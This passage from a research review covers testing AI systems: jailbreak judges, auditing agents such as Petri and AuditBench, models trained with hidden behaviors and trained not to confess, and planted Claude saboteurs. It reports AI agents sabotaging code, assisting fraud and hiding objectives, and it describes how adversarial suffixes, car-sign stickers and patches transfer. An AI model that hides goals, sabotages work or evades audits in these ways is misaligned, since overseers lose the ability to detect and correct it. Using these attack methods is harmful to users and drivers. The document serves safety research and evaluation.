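where π is the share of all responses that are real failures, *η* is the chance that the judge flags a real failure and *φ* is the chance that it flags anything else. It estimates *η* at 0.9 and *φ* at 0.3 for common keyword rules. If 10 of 1,000 responses are real failures, such a judge flags 9 of them along with 297 others, so only 3 percent of its flags are correct. Cutting *φ* to 0.01 would raise this to 48 percent, still less than half.

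### Nineteen failures out of 312

In *Specification-Based Testing of Large Language Models* (October 2026), Moshood, Bolante and colleagues started with 97 harmful requests from a public benchmark. Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 each refused more than 95 percent of them. Software then reworded the requests, for example by paraphrasing them or replacing one social group with another, to produce 1,836 variants meant to keep the harmful intent. Three automated classifiers voted on whether each response was a refusal, and the researchers checked every flag by hand.

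They flagged 312 cases in which a model refused the original request but seemed to comply with a variant. Three researchers then checked whether the variant still asked for the same harmful thing and, if it did or might have, whether the response provided it.

| Result of the human check | Cases |
|---|---|
| The variant had lost the harmful intent | 159 |
| The researchers could not agree on the variant's intent | 18 |
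| The response did not really comply | 94 |
| The response was unclear or disputed | 22 |
| Confirmed failure | 19 |

So the prompt was the problem in about half of the cases. If a paraphrase of a request for a threatening letter drops the threat, the model should write the letter. A classifier that labels this as compliance is correct, but it shouldn't be counted as a failure. In another 94 cases, the classifiers misclassified the response. A reply can discuss a subject or offer other help without doing what the user asked.

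Checking the prompts in advance would have given false reassurance. In a sample of 150 variants, 89.3 percent kept the harmful intent, but only 28.2 percent of the flagged variants did. A well-behaved model will answer a variant that has become harmless, so the search picks out the generator's mistakes, as also happened with Wiles and colleagues' generated pictures.

Rerunning the prompts wouldn't have removed the false alarms either, because a harmless question gets a helpful answer every time. When the team repeated each flagged prompt four times, the classifiers still counted about 80 percent of the responses as compliance.

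The models had refused the original request in 3,417 of the tested variant-model pairs. The failure rate in these pairs was 9.1 percent according to the classifiers but 0.6 percent (19 failures) according to the human check. The lower figure is also uncertain, because the researchers' agreement was only moderate (0.557 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance) and they didn't count unclear cases. The 19 failures still contradicted six of the nine claims from the developers' own safety documents that the team could test this way.

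Other judges have done much better. In *ARES* (2026), three security researchers agreed with a language-model judge on 96 percent of the responses it had labeled unsafe, in a sample of 100 from an adaptive search. They checked only the responses, not whether a prompt had kept some original meaning, and real failures were probably much more common than in the study by Moshood and colleagues. So the 6 percent confirmed there is not a general rate for automated judges, but it does show how far off an unchecked count can be when the target rarely fails and the prompt-writing software is unreliable.

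Judges also miss failures. *Safe in the Future, Dangerous in the Past* (2025) compared an automated judge with two experts on 270 responses and reports a false-negative rate of 9.6 percent, which is 26 misses out of all 270 responses. The judge's other published scores imply that about 195 responses were real violations, so it missed about 13 percent of those. The missed cases tended to involve subtle harm.

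Perez and colleagues suggest lowering the threshold at which a classifier flags a reply, which catches more failures but gives people more false alarms to review. A tester can also have people read a random sample of the unflagged replies. Moshood and colleagues checked only the flagged cases, which left 3,105 unread. If 1 percent of those were failures, the classifiers missed 31, more than the 19 the study confirmed.

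## Agents that investigate language models with several tools

An investigator model writes a prompt to elicit a behavior it has been given a description of, but an auditing agent often starts with less, perhaps only a target model and an instruction to find out what is odd about it. The agent is a language model running in a loop, with software that lets it call tools. One tool might send the target a message, while another searches its training data or reads its activations. After each call, the agent records the result, proposes an explanation and chooses the next call. When its budget runs out, it writes a report.

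In a run that Anthropic described in July 2025, an agent used a tool that reads activations, and the output suggested that the target model recommended bottled water too often. The agent tested this guess and confirmed it. A prompt search can't change direction like this, because the tester chooses the score it optimizes before the search starts. The freedom to change direction has a drawback, though, since the same agent tended to fixate on its early guesses.

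### Petri

Petri is an open-source auditing agent that Anthropic launched in October 2025. The company has since released a third version and handed development to Meridian Labs, a nonprofit that builds AI evaluations.

An audit uses three models: an auditor, a target and a judge. The auditor receives a seed, a short description of something to explore. It writes the target's system prompt (the standing instructions for a conversation) and simulates the user and everything else the target interacts with, including the contents of any file the target tries to open. If the target resists, the auditor can return to an earlier point in the conversation and try something else. Afterward, the judge scores the transcript from 1 to 10 on dimensions such as sycophancy and cites the messages behind each score. The current documentation, Meridian Labs' *Inspect Petri*, lists more than 170 seeds and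 38 dimensions, with a default limit of 30 turns. The standard setup needs only black-box access.

A target model can sometimes tell from invented surroundings that it is being tested. An add-on described in Meridian Labs' *Petri Dish* runs the target inside real coding software, with its real system prompt and tools. Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger (2026), in *Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources*, gave the auditor real system prompts, tool definitions and codebases. Their measure of how hard it is to tell an audit from real use rose from an average of 4.6 to 32.8 percent in audits for cheating on coding tasks. The rate of cheating did not change significantly.

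Petri's scores can depend heavily on what material the auditor is given. In *Audit tools of the trade*, Slater, Lundqvist and colleagues (2026) ran about 20 audits per condition with four auditor-target pairs. When they gave the auditor a real codebase, the average score for cheating fell from 4.8 to 1.3 in one pair and from 3.9 to 1.8 in another. The other two pairs scored near the minimum with or without the codebase. When they instead gave the auditor transcripts of the target attempting a related benchmark, the average score rose in all four pairs, in one case from 1.7 to 6.1.

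Most of that rise also appeared when the auditor saw only the abstract of the benchmark's paper, so the auditor had probably learned how to set up a tempting task rather than anything about the particular target. Neither resource had a consistent effect on sycophancy or harmful compliance. A Petri score therefore depends on the auditor as well as the target. Researchers can use it to compare models under identical settings, but not to estimate how often users will encounter a behavior.

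### AuditBench's 56 models

Petri's scores also don't show what an audit missed. To measure that, researchers need targets with known flaws, like the image classifier with 12 planted trojans. For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from 2024, to play a fictional assistant with one of 14 hidden behaviors. Some behaviors, such as flattery, appear in most conversations, while others depend on the context. For example, one model gives Anthropic researchers only positive feedback, another subtly favors Russia's interests in policy discussions, and another invents citations about AI safety.

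The team planted each behavior in two ways. They trained half of the models on 6,000 conversations, 3,000 of which demonstrated the behavior, and the other half on 40,000 synthetic documents about fictional evaluations in which the assistant had shown the behavior.

In a March 2026 post, Sheshadri and colleagues reported that, when asked, the document-trained models admitted to the behavior on about 51 percent of test prompts and the conversation-trained ones on 9 percent. They therefore trained the models not to confess, using two methods. Supervised fine-tuning used conversations from which a language model had removed the confessions. Kahneman-Tversky optimization (KTO) also used the original confessions, as examples to avoid, and reduced confessing further. There is one model for each combination of the 14 behaviors, two ways of planting them and two kinds of training against confession,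 for a total of 56.

The auditing agent was Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from Anthropic. It could always chat with the target, and in 12 of the 13 configurations it had one other kind of tool. After writing 25,000 tokens, it submitted up to ten guesses, and a judge model counted the run as a success if any guess matched the planted behavior. The team ran every configuration 16 times on each target, so each overall success rate below covers 896 runs.

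| What the agent had besides chat | How it works | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | | 35.5% |
| Prefilling, user sampling or text completion | The same techniques as in the next three rows, but the agent writes each input | 34.5% to 35.0% |
| Scaffolded text completion | A helper model writes many varied openings, which the target continues as plain text | 58.0% |
| Scaffolded user sampling | The target writes the user's next message in many conversations | 53.2% |
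| Scaffolded prefilling | The helper writes the first words of many of the target's replies | 51.6% |
| Petri summaries | The agent can read 50 transcripts from Petri audits, with summaries | 30.9% |
| Honesty steering | The tool changes the target's activations to make it more honest | 22.3% |

Allowing ten guesses is generous, because wrong guesses aren't penalized. Like the image benchmark, AuditBench doesn't measure false alarms, because every target had something to find.

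The helper, which writes 20 or 100 inputs per call, made a large difference. Without it, the same three techniques were no better than chatting.

Scaffolded text completion, the best tool, succeeded in 58 percent of runs overall but did much better on models trained on documents. Its success rate on those models was 86.6 percent when they had supervised training against confession and 82.6 percent when they had KTO instead. The four groups of models are equal in size, so its rate on the conversation-trained models must have been about 31 percent. This is probably because a model trained on documents about its own behavior tends to write similar documents when it continues plain text, much as trojaned models reproduce their poisoned examples when Microsoft's scanner is run on them. A model that learned a behavior another way may have no such text to reproduce.

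User sampling, which has the target model write the user's messages, could work on both kinds of model. The agent rarely discovered the favoritism toward Anthropic researchers by chatting, but with user sampling the target invented users who said they worked at Anthropic, which gave the agent a hypothesis to test. When the targets had supervised training against confession, the agent found the favoritism in 15 of 16 runs on the document-trained model and 14 of 16 on the conversation-trained one.

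### Tools that use the model's internals

Five of the configurations relied on white-box access. Two of them steered the target by adding a fixed pattern to its activations. One pattern came from comparing honest and dishonest replies, and the other from prompts that tend to draw out confessions. The third configuration used a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that breaks activations down into features, many of which people can label. The fourth used the logit lens, which shows which tokens the target would predict from a middle layer's activations. The fifth used an activation oracle, a language model trained to describe another model's activations in words.

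These tools helped on one of the four groups, the document-trained models with supervised training against confession. On these models, chat alone succeeded in 40.2 percent of runs, and the five tools averaged 46.9 percent. Honesty steering did 11 points worse than chat, so the other four averaged about 51 percent, with activation oracles and confession steering the strongest. Sparse autoencoders gave little benefit overall, but they helped with a model that argued against AI regulation. The agent identified that behavior in 1 of 16 runs by chatting and in 8 of 16 after seeing that features related to AI governance were active. Scaffolded text completion and scaffolded prefilling did better, each succeeding in 15 of 16 runs.

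On conversation-trained models with the same training against confession, the success rate was about 34 percent with or without white-box tools. On models trained with KTO, white-box tools were 3.5 to 3.8 points worse than chat on average. The conversation-trained KTO models were the hardest. Nine of the 12 added tools lowered the agent's success rate on them, and none raised it by more than 2.1 points.

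Tuning could explain some of this contrast. The team adjusted its tools on 12 of the 56 models, none of them trained with KTO. Six of the 12, including the opponent of AI regulation, were among the 14 models on which white-box tools helped. But the other six were conversation-trained models, a group on which the tools did not clearly help, so tuning can't fully explain the contrast.

### The tool-to-agent gap

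Sheshadri and colleagues also tested the tools without the agent by having a judge check whether their output contained evidence of the planted behavior. Some tools did well on this test but didn't help the agent. The team calls this the tool-to-agent gap and gives three reasons for it.

Agents often don't use the tools they have. In two thirds of the runs that offered plain text completion, the agent never called it. Scaffolded text completion reliably revealed certain behaviors, but the agent found them in only about 15 percent of those runs. When the agent could write the first words of the target's reply, it often chose words that the target would probably have written anyway.

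Tools can also distract agents. Agents that read Petri's summaries questioned the target about a third as often as agents with chat alone, and half of them used those questions to pursue ideas from the summaries, such as self-preservation. Agents with the summaries identified the models that defer to mistaken users in 41 of 64 runs, compared with 17 for chat alone, but identified the models that give heavy weight to animal welfare in only 37 runs, compared with 60 for chat alone. Honesty steering distracted agents more, because the steered models often reported faults they didn't have.

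Finally, an agent can see the evidence and draw the wrong conclusion. One target cheated on programming problems by writing code that worked only for the test cases. The sparse autoencoder showed features about the input and output formats of competitive programming, but the agents then asked generic questions about puzzles and code. Petri's summaries described another target becoming more enthusiastic as conversations went on, and the agents mistook this for sycophancy.

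A stronger agent might do better on all three counts, and the team suggests that scaffolding, such as the helper model, may matter less as agents become more capable. The ranking of tools may therefore partly reflect how much work each one saves a weak agent. Petri scored low, but the team used its first version with default seeds, which mostly presented opportunities for serious sabotage and were not designed to cover the 14 behaviors.

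### The auditing game of 2025

AuditBench built on a 2025 experiment in which Anthropic researchers gave four teams of people a model with a hidden objective. Three of the teams identified the objective. The model had learned from synthetic documents about 52 supposed biases of reward models, the models that score answers during training. According to these documents, reward models gave higher scores to answers that recommended films or added chocolate to recipes. The model's objective was to get high scores by exploiting such biases, even when users wouldn't want it to.

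The success rate of three in four is much higher than AuditBench's 35.5 percent, but the auditors had different evidence. They could analyze the training data and use a sparse autoencoder trained with the synthetic documents. When Anthropic later gave an auditing agent the same challenge, searching the training data and interpreting the model's internals were key to winning. Searching the data could reveal the biases because some of the documents described them outright. AuditBench's agent had no tool for searching training data, and outside auditors of commercial models rarely have one either.

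Anthropic's agent found the objective in 13 percent of runs when working alone, and in 42 percent when an outer loop combined the findings of many agents. The researchers developed the agent on this game, so it might do worse on a new one.

Conversation-based techniques revealed less. In the original game, user sampling produced information about the biases in 1.2 percent of samples, and having the model continue a text about "the assistant" did so in 11.4 percent. Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025) rebuilt the model from Llama 3.3 70B in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*. When they trained it not to confess, both rates dropped to nearly zero. A standard sparse autoencoder still contained a feature that activated when the model followed one of the biases. The feature also activated on chemistry and other technical text, and the team was unsure whether an auditor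 would have understood it.

### Audits before release

Developers already use such agents on models they plan to release. For the Claude 4 models in 2025, Anthropic built an agent that held hundreds of probing conversations in parallel. Its findings included the "spiritual bliss" state, in which Claude Opus 4's conversations drifted toward spiritual themes. In a test on models with planted behaviors, the agent found 7 of the 10 behaviors, but a person had to review the many suspicious transcripts it produced.

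Petri has been part of the alignment assessment of every Claude model since Sonnet 4.5, according to Anthropic. Much of its value in these assessments comes from comparing models. *Overview*, an outside summary of Anthropic's report on the 2026 model Claude Mythos Preview, describes an automated audit of 2,300 sessions that found improvements on nearly every safety measure. But *Section 4a* of the same summary quotes Anthropic's conclusion that the model probably posed the greatest alignment-related risk of any Anthropic model so far. An average audit score doesn't capture the greater damage a more capable model can do on the rare occasions when it misbehaves.

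Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (January 2026) blind-tested a lighter version of this process in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*. They trained three versions of Claude Sonnet 4.5 to sabotage work at Anthropic, without training them to hide it, and added two harmless versions. The audit produced about 2,100 transcripts per model. Bowman, who does the same job in real audits, then had two hours to decide which models were saboteurs. He classified all five correctly. Flipping a coin for each model would achieve this about 3 percent of the time.

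The agent's report and average scores exposed only one saboteur. For the other two, the summaries of individual transcripts almost always flagged the sabotage, but the overall report left it out. Bowman found it by reading the transcripts with the highest scores. The agent failed partly because the two harmless versions also misbehaved more than Anthropic's released models, which hid the difference in the averages. Compared with the released Sonnet 4.5, all three saboteurs would have stood out. But none of the three tried to avoid detection, so the test doesn't show how well the audit would work on a model that did.

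Other audits have examined models from several developers. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) describes models that sabotaged code, assisted fraud, mislabeled data and coached whistleblowers while acting as autonomous agents. Slater and colleagues list it among the studies that used Petri.

### Planted and natural behaviors

AuditBench is a useful guide to real audits only if planted behaviors are about as hard to find as those that arise in ordinary training. In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) tested how much the planting method matters. They used seven training methods to give small language models harmless quirks, such as a preference for Italian food, and adjusted the training so that models with the same quirk showed it about equally often.

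Four white-box techniques still varied widely in how well they revealed the quirks. Quirks were often harder to detect when the team mixed them into the model's original training instead of adding them afterward. They were usually even harder to detect in models trained on the outputs of another model with the quirk. If natural behaviors are spread through training data in a similar way, tests on the usual models, with quirks added afterward, overstate how well white-box tools work.

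There is also evidence of an error in the other direction, because planting a behavior can damage the rest of the model, which may make the behavior harder to find than it would be in a healthy model. *How to train your model organism* (Wang, Bau and Wallace, 2026) reports that in 80 publicly released models with planted decision rules, chat quality averaged 85.7 percent of the original model's score. In 19 models with quirks from Szablewski and colleagues' project, the better a model had kept its general knowledge, the more clearly the logit lens revealed its quirk, with a correlation of 0.76. The sample is small, and the correlation doesn't establish that damage made the quirks harder to detect.

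Planting can also introduce unintended flaws. Sheshadri and colleagues found that 11.2 percent of their KTO training pairs taught the models to write a user's message instead of a reply, so the models sometimes answered and then invented the user's response. The scores above come from experiments the team repeated after correcting the data and retraining the models.

A more direct approach is to test a tool on behaviors that nobody planted. Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, did this with a method based on how easily a model learns a behavior. They train the target on blatant examples of a suspected behavior but update only a random fraction, *p*, of the trainable weights. They then compare the result with full training:

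*R* = *e*(*p*) / *e*(1)

Here *e* is a judge's score for how strongly the model shows the behavior on new prompts. If full training raises the score to 8 and limited training raises it to 2, *R* is 0.25. A model that already has the tendency should need less training to show it, so its *R* should be higher.

An earlier prompt search had found that Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, an open model, sometimes falsely claimed to have run code. It had found no prompts that made the model lash out in anger or recommend hard drugs. With 5 percent of the trainable weights, *R* was 0.64 for the false claims about code and 0.00 for the other two behaviors. The method also distinguished seven AuditBench models from the model they were built on. The team had selected these seven because they showed their planted behavior clearly.

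The tester must already suspect the behavior and be able to fine-tune the target, but doesn't need to know which prompts trigger the behavior. Kane and colleagues have not compared the method with other tools in a realistic audit, where the auditor would have to decide which behaviors to try.

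## Whether findings transfer to deployed systems

Researchers found most of the failures described so far by testing a model on its own, often with white-box access. The products people use are harder to inspect and contain more than a model, so a failure found in the lab may have to persist through several changes before it affects anyone. An input made using a surrogate model has to work on the target, which has different weights. A pattern designed on a screen has to work when printed and filmed from varying distances and in varying light. The rest of the product may then correct or block the model's mistake. A car's software may combine many camera frames before it shows the driver a speed limit, and a chat service may filter the model's reply.

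If each of these three steps eliminated half of the remaining inputs, only one in eight would survive all three. A success rate is therefore hard to interpret unless the tester reports which steps the test included, and many tests include only one or two.

### Four commercial cars

In *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) tested four cars from the 2023 and 2024 model years that read traffic signs through a windshield camera and display them to the driver. They put printed stickers on real signs and checked whether the cars still displayed the signs.

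The stickers came from three published attacks, known as RP₂, SIB and FTE. Each had already worked on models other than the one used to make it. None of the original code was public, so the team rebuilt the attacks from the papers and consulted their authors. On the models they were made for, the rebuilt RP₂ and FTE worked about as well as the originals, and the rebuilt SIB worked better. The team then used each attack to make stickers on two surrogate models, both public object detectors.

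One car recognized only stop signs, two recognized only speed limit signs, and one recognized both, which makes five pairs of car and sign. Testing each pair with three attacks and two surrogates gave 30 combinations. The team drove past each sign three times.

| Attack | Success on other models, from the original paper | Combinations that hid the sign from a car |
|---|---|---|
| RP₂ | 18.9% | 1 of 10 |
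| SIB | 46.1% | 1 of 10 |
| FTE | 89.8% | 0 of 10 |
| All three | 51.6% (average) | 2 of 30 (6.67%) |

The stickers had no effect in 28 of the 30 combinations. In the other two, they hid the sign on all three drives. Both successes were against the stop-sign function of the one car that recognized both kinds of sign. The 6.67 percent average is therefore of little use to an owner of that car, because two of the six stickers (33.3 percent) worked on its stop-sign function and none worked on the other four functions tested.

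The original transfer rates also predicted poorly which attack would work. FTE had the highest rate, and its developers had reported fooling an unnamed model of commercial car, but it hid nothing from these four cars. RP₂ had the lowest rate but produced one of the two successes.

In only three drives, a sticker that worked half the time would fail every time in one case out of eight, so a few of the 28 might have had some effect with more attempts. But such a sticker would usually give a mixed result, and none of the 30 combinations did.

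Wang, Xie and colleagues estimate that their results apply to at least 33.2 percent of the cars with sign recognition sold in the United States in 2023. That estimate is generous because it counts every car sold by five brands, while the team tested one model from each of four. The published list includes a fifth car as a decoy to keep the manufacturers anonymous. The team also did all its drives at 5 miles per hour, on the roof of a parking structure, on sunny afternoons.

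### Spatial memorization

The team looked for a reason for the low success rate and found that three of the four cars store a detected sign until they pass its position, a design the team calls spatial memorization. Ordinary object tracking typically keeps a detection for three seconds at most. To test for spatial memorization, the researchers showed a sign to a stationary car for one to three seconds, hid it, waited up to a minute and then drove past the spot. The three cars behaved every time as though the sign were still there.

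To hide a sign from such a car, a sticker has to work at every moment when the camera could detect the sign, because a single detection is enough for the car to store it. Suppose that the sticker works 90 percent of the time at each of 20 independent moments. The chance that it works at all of them is

0.9²⁰ ≈ 0.12

A false sign needs to succeed only once. If it fools the car just 10 percent of the time at each moment, the chance that it succeeds at least once is

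1 − 0.9²⁰ ≈ 0.88

Each additional moment makes it harder to hide a sign and easier to make a false one appear.

| Detection moments | Hiding a sign, at 90% per moment | Making a false sign appear, at 10% per moment |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 10% |
| 5 | 59% | 41% |
| 20 | 12% | 88% |

For ordinary driving, Wang, Xie and colleagues assume two to five such moments, since a sign is in view for at least a few seconds and a car can store it within one second. Twenty is closer to the conditions of their own test, which started about 50 meters away, a distance that takes a car about 22 seconds to cover at 5 miles per hour. The slow approach probably made hiding a sign harder than it would be on a street.

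The calculation also depends on the moments being independent, which they aren't. The light on a sticker changes little from one second to the next, so a sticker that works now will probably work a second later. If the outcomes were perfectly linked, the sticker would hide the sign 90 percent of the time, however long the approach took. The true figure would lie between 12 and 90 percent.

Earlier papers usually measured success as the average over camera frames. Wang, Xie and colleagues recalculated it by multiplying the success rates along the approach, for a range of normal speeds and storage times. On the model it was made for, the RP₂ sticker almost always worked at 20 to 30 meters but only 10 percent of the time at 5 to 10 meters. Its average success rate was 56.8 percent, but its estimated chance of hiding the sign for the whole approach was 6.6 percent. The recalculation lowered the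 success rate from 47.5 to 5.2 percent for FTE and from 87.1 to 45.1 percent for SIB.

They did the same for stickers tested on six public models that had not been used to make them. The average success rate was 39.1 percent by the usual measure and 12.6 percent over the whole approach. The second number is much closer to the 6.67 percent measured on the cars, so much of the gap between the original papers and the road test may come from measuring success per frame in the papers and per approach on the road.

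The results for individual cars fit this explanation less well. The only car that the stickers fooled stores its detections. The one car that doesn't store them resisted all six stickers tried on it, so something else must have protected it. The cars' models may differ too much from the surrogates, but the manufacturers don't publish how their systems work.

False signs should benefit from the same design. On the model it was made for, SIB's false sign worked in about a third as many frames as its hiding sticker did. Over a whole approach, though, its estimated success rate was 87.6 percent, compared with 45.1 percent for hiding. On the six other models, the estimates were 64.2 percent for false signs and 12.4 percent for hiding. The team didn't test false signs on the four cars, so the study doesn't show whether the higher estimates hold on a real vehicle. If they do, false signs will also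 be harder to defend against, because the defense would have to work at every moment instead of just once.

### Newer claims of physical transfer

Several papers from 2025 and 2026 report physical attacks that transfer well. None of the three discussed here tested a commercial car.

In *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Object Detection in Autonomous Driving*, Zhu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) made a patch using two public object detectors at once and tested it on those two and a third, SSD. Only the SSD result measures transfer to a new model. On a standard set of photographs, SSD's mean average precision, a score out of 100 for finding and labeling objects, was 56.9 with a plain gray patch and 32.1 with the optimized one. The best earlier patch in the comparison lowered it to 37.5. The team also printed patches, photographed them in real scenes and published examples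 of people and vehicles that detectors missed. They describe the physical success rates as high but give no numbers.

In *Beyond Crash*, Sun, Li and colleagues (2026) attacked self-driving software with a screen on the back of the vehicle in front. The screen changed its picture in response to the following car's movements, to try to lead it to a different destination. This worked on 34 of 39 routes against each of two driving models, though the tests took place in the CARLA simulator. In a separate test on four routes, the team tried pictures made for one version of a driving model on two other versions. The car completed the false route in six of the eight cases and covered at least 79 percent of it in the other two. All three versions used the same type of network to process images, so this was a fairly small change of model.

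The physical test used a Donkey Car, a small hobbyist robot car, which drove indoors behind another one carrying a phone. In one of the two rooms, the car steered an average of 20.5 degrees left when the phone showed the "left" picture and 13.1 degrees right when it showed the "right" one. Without a picture, it steered almost straight. A bright screen alone can't explain the result, because the two pictures caused opposite turns. The pictures clearly worked through a real camera, but the car relied on a single driving model to steer, and a production vehicle may have other sensors and checks that would catch the error.

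Guo, Jia and colleagues (2025), in *PhysPatch*, came closer to deployed products by testing commercial vision-language models. They used a patch to try to make the models report a nonexistent stop sign in photographs taken from a car. The patch covered about 1 percent of the picture, and they made it with public versions of CLIP, so they needed no access to the target models. Across 992 photographs, it succeeded on 40.3 percent with GPT-4o, 26.1 percent with GPT-4.1 and 14.5 percent with Claude Sonnet 4. The models never reported the false sign in unaltered photographs, and two older patch methods succeeded less than 2 percent of the time on each model.

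These rates show that a patch made on public models can affect a commercial service. The exact frequency is less certain because GPT-4o was both a target and the judge, comparing each description with the intended one and counting a similarity score above 0.5 as a success. Asking the models what the car should do next gave similar rates of 37.4, 25.4 and 11.8 percent, so when a model reported the false sign, it usually based its driving decision on that sign too.

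Printing the patch roughly halved its success rate. The team tested ten real scenes on four models, and the patch succeeded in 15 of 40 digital tests and 8 of 40 printed ones. On GPT-4o, it succeeded in five scenes digitally and two when printed. Success rates were also lower when an attack could alter only a patch of the picture. M-Attack's developers had advertised rates above 90 percent on GPT-4o and similar models when the method could alter the whole picture. In the comparison by Guo, Jia and colleagues, the same method restricted to a patch reached 29.4 percent on GPT-4o, though the pictures and the task were different.

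All the commercial models in this comparison date from 2024 or 2025, and newer ones may respond differently. The models tested were general-purpose ones answering questions about photographs. The team left out models built for driving, on the grounds that they work only in narrow settings.

| Study | What the team tested | Steps included | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang, Xie and colleagues | Four commercial cars | New model, printing, whole product | 2 of 30 combinations hid the sign |
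| Guo, Jia and colleagues | Vision-language models, including commercial ones | New model, with printing in ten scenes | 8 of 40 printed tests succeeded |
| Sun and colleagues | Driving models in a simulator, and a small indoor car | A screen and camera indoors, a new model version in a separate test | 34 of 39 simulated routes hijacked |
| Zhu and colleagues | Three public object detectors | One new model, printing | No physical success rate published |

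The newer results are compatible with the road test. They show that a patch can still work after it is printed or used on a different model, as the two successful stickers did, but they give no reason to expect that a typical patch will work on a typical car.

### Optimized text

Adversarial text does not have to be printed, so the main obstacle for an outside tester is that text developed on one model must work on another. Some of the gibberish prompts found by greedy coordinate search worked on new models, and many people concluded that such text transfers almost universally.

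*Universal Adversarial Triggers Are Not Universal* (Meade, Patel and Reddy, 2024) tested transfer between models on 13 open models. They used the search to make suffixes, short strings of tokens added to the end of a harmful request, and measured how much each suffix raised the share of requests that a model answered harmfully. Suffixes made on the models used in the original work transferred to some of the others, but had no effect on average on three models. Suffixes made on either the smaller or the larger version of Llama 2 didn't work on the other.

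Some of these suffixes failed even on the models used to make them. Those made on the larger Llama 2 raised its share of harmful answers by only 4 percentage points, so there was little effect to transfer. When the team searched on both versions together, two of the three suffixes it found had no effect on either.

How a model was trained to refuse better predicted whether the suffixes would work on it. Models trained on comparisons between better and worse answers resisted the suffixes, while models trained only to imitate example answers were easy to attack. Several models in the second group refused nearly every harmful request that had no suffix, so testing them only with plain requests would have made them look safe.

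Meade and colleagues also tested two commercial models. The suffixes worked on GPT-3.5 Turbo but had little effect on GPT-4. The researchers gave these results little weight because OpenAI might have blocked known suffixes, and nobody outside the company knew what filters or hidden instructions it had added. An outside tester who gets a refusal can't tell whether the model or another part of the product blocked the prompt. Both models are long out of date, so these results can't be used to estimate how today's services would respond.

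In October 2025, a larger study by Ball, Hasrati and colleagues, *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models*, looked for properties that predict transfer. For each of four small open models, they made 10,000 suffixes, 100 for each of 100 harmful requests. They then tried each suffix on the other 99 requests.

Their main predictor uses the refusal direction, a pattern in a model's activations that is linked to refusing. It is the difference between two averages:

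*v* = (average activations on harmful requests) − (average activations on harmless requests)

Let *a* be the activations for a request on its own and *a*′ the activations for the same request with a suffix. The suffix's push is

push = *a*·*v* − *a*′·*v*

A suffix's push is how much it lowers a request's score along the refusal direction. If it lowers the score from 6 to 2, the push is 4. Suffixes with a larger push transferred more often in all four models. When the push was one standard deviation larger, the odds of success were 3.6 to 35 times as high, depending on the model. A factor of 3.6 is the difference between a 10 percent chance of success and about a 29 percent chance.

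Requests that already lay further along the refusal direction were harder to move in three of the four models. A suffix made for one request was only slightly more likely to work on a request with a similar meaning than on an unrelated one, and similarity explained less than 5 percent of the variation in success. The suffix's push, the request's starting position and the size of the suffix's other effects together explained between 19 and 69 percent.

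These are correlations, and the experiments that tested for a cause found small effects. Rewording requests to shift their position along the refusal direction had the predicted effect on success, but the correlations were only −0.08 and −0.18 in the two models tested.

Most of this evidence also concerns transfer between requests on one model. For transfer between models, the study covers only one pair, Llama 3.2 1B and Qwen 2.5 3B. Suffixes made on Llama, which was harder to fool, worked better on Qwen than Qwen's did on Llama. The push predicted success from Llama to Qwen, but there were too few successes from Qwen to Llama to find a pattern. An outside tester might reasonably choose a surrogate that is hard to fool, though one pair of models is weak evidence for a general rule. That tester could not use the push to predict success, because calculating it requires the target's activations.

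### Adversarial strategies in Go

The clearest case of a failure that transferred comes from the board game Go. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained a second network, the adversary, to beat KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program at the time. The adversary played many games against a fixed copy of KataGo, starting from random play and facing stronger versions as it improved. It could run KataGo's network on any position but couldn't read its weights.

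The first adversary won by getting KataGo to pass too early, when the adversary was ahead under the rules used for computer Go. It won 99.9 percent of games, but only when KataGo chose its moves without looking ahead. The team blocked this trick by restricting when KataGo could pass, then searched for an adversary again.

The new adversary exploited a more serious weakness by luring KataGo into building a large ring-shaped group of stones and then capturing the whole group. Against the protected version, it won all 1,048 games in which KataGo didn't look ahead, and 95.7 percent when KataGo examined 4,096 positions per move, enough to make KataGo much stronger than any human player. Against the ordinary version, the adversary still won 72 percent of games when KataGo examined 10 million positions per move. Training the adversary took less than 14 percent of the computing power used to train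 KataGo.

Amateurs can beat the adversary, so it must have beaten KataGo by exploiting a particular weakness rather than by playing better Go.

The same adversary beat other superhuman Go programs without further training. People also learned its strategy and consistently beat several of these programs without a computer's help. These human wins are stronger evidence about the cause than another success rate would be, because a person can't reproduce the adversary's exact calculations. The weakness must lie in something a person can recognize and repeat. Similarly, pasting a traffic light into an image showed that an image classifier was responding to more than hidden pixel patterns.

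Attacks on Go programs avoid some of the obstacles that adversarial stickers and suffixes face. A legal move is the same input whether a network or a person plays it, whereas a sticker can lose detail when printed. Go programs also learn in similar ways, mostly by playing against themselves, so they may have missed the same kinds of position. But the test covered more than the network alone, because the weakness remained when the programs looked ahead, which is a large part of what makes them strong.

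KataGo's developers began training it on ring-shaped positions after the attack became known, but *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024) reports that new adversaries still beat the retrained networks. One won 91 percent of games against the December 2023 network with a different trick, in which KataGo repeatedly gave away two stones. Another used a ring to win 56 percent of games against the May 2024 network, even when KataGo examined 65,536 positions per move. The two win rates don't show a trend, because the tricks and the amounts of look-ahead were different. A human expert could also reproduce these attacks.

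### A developer testing its own product

A company that tests its own product has the model's weights and doesn't need a surrogate. If the product accepts text or uploaded pictures, the company doesn't need to print anything either, since a user could send the same input that caused the failure in the lab. It only has to send that input to the complete product to see whether the other parts stop the failure. It can also check its records to see whether the model refused or a filter intervened, which the outside testers of GPT-4 could not do. By contrast, a carmaker testing a sign still has to print it and drive past it.

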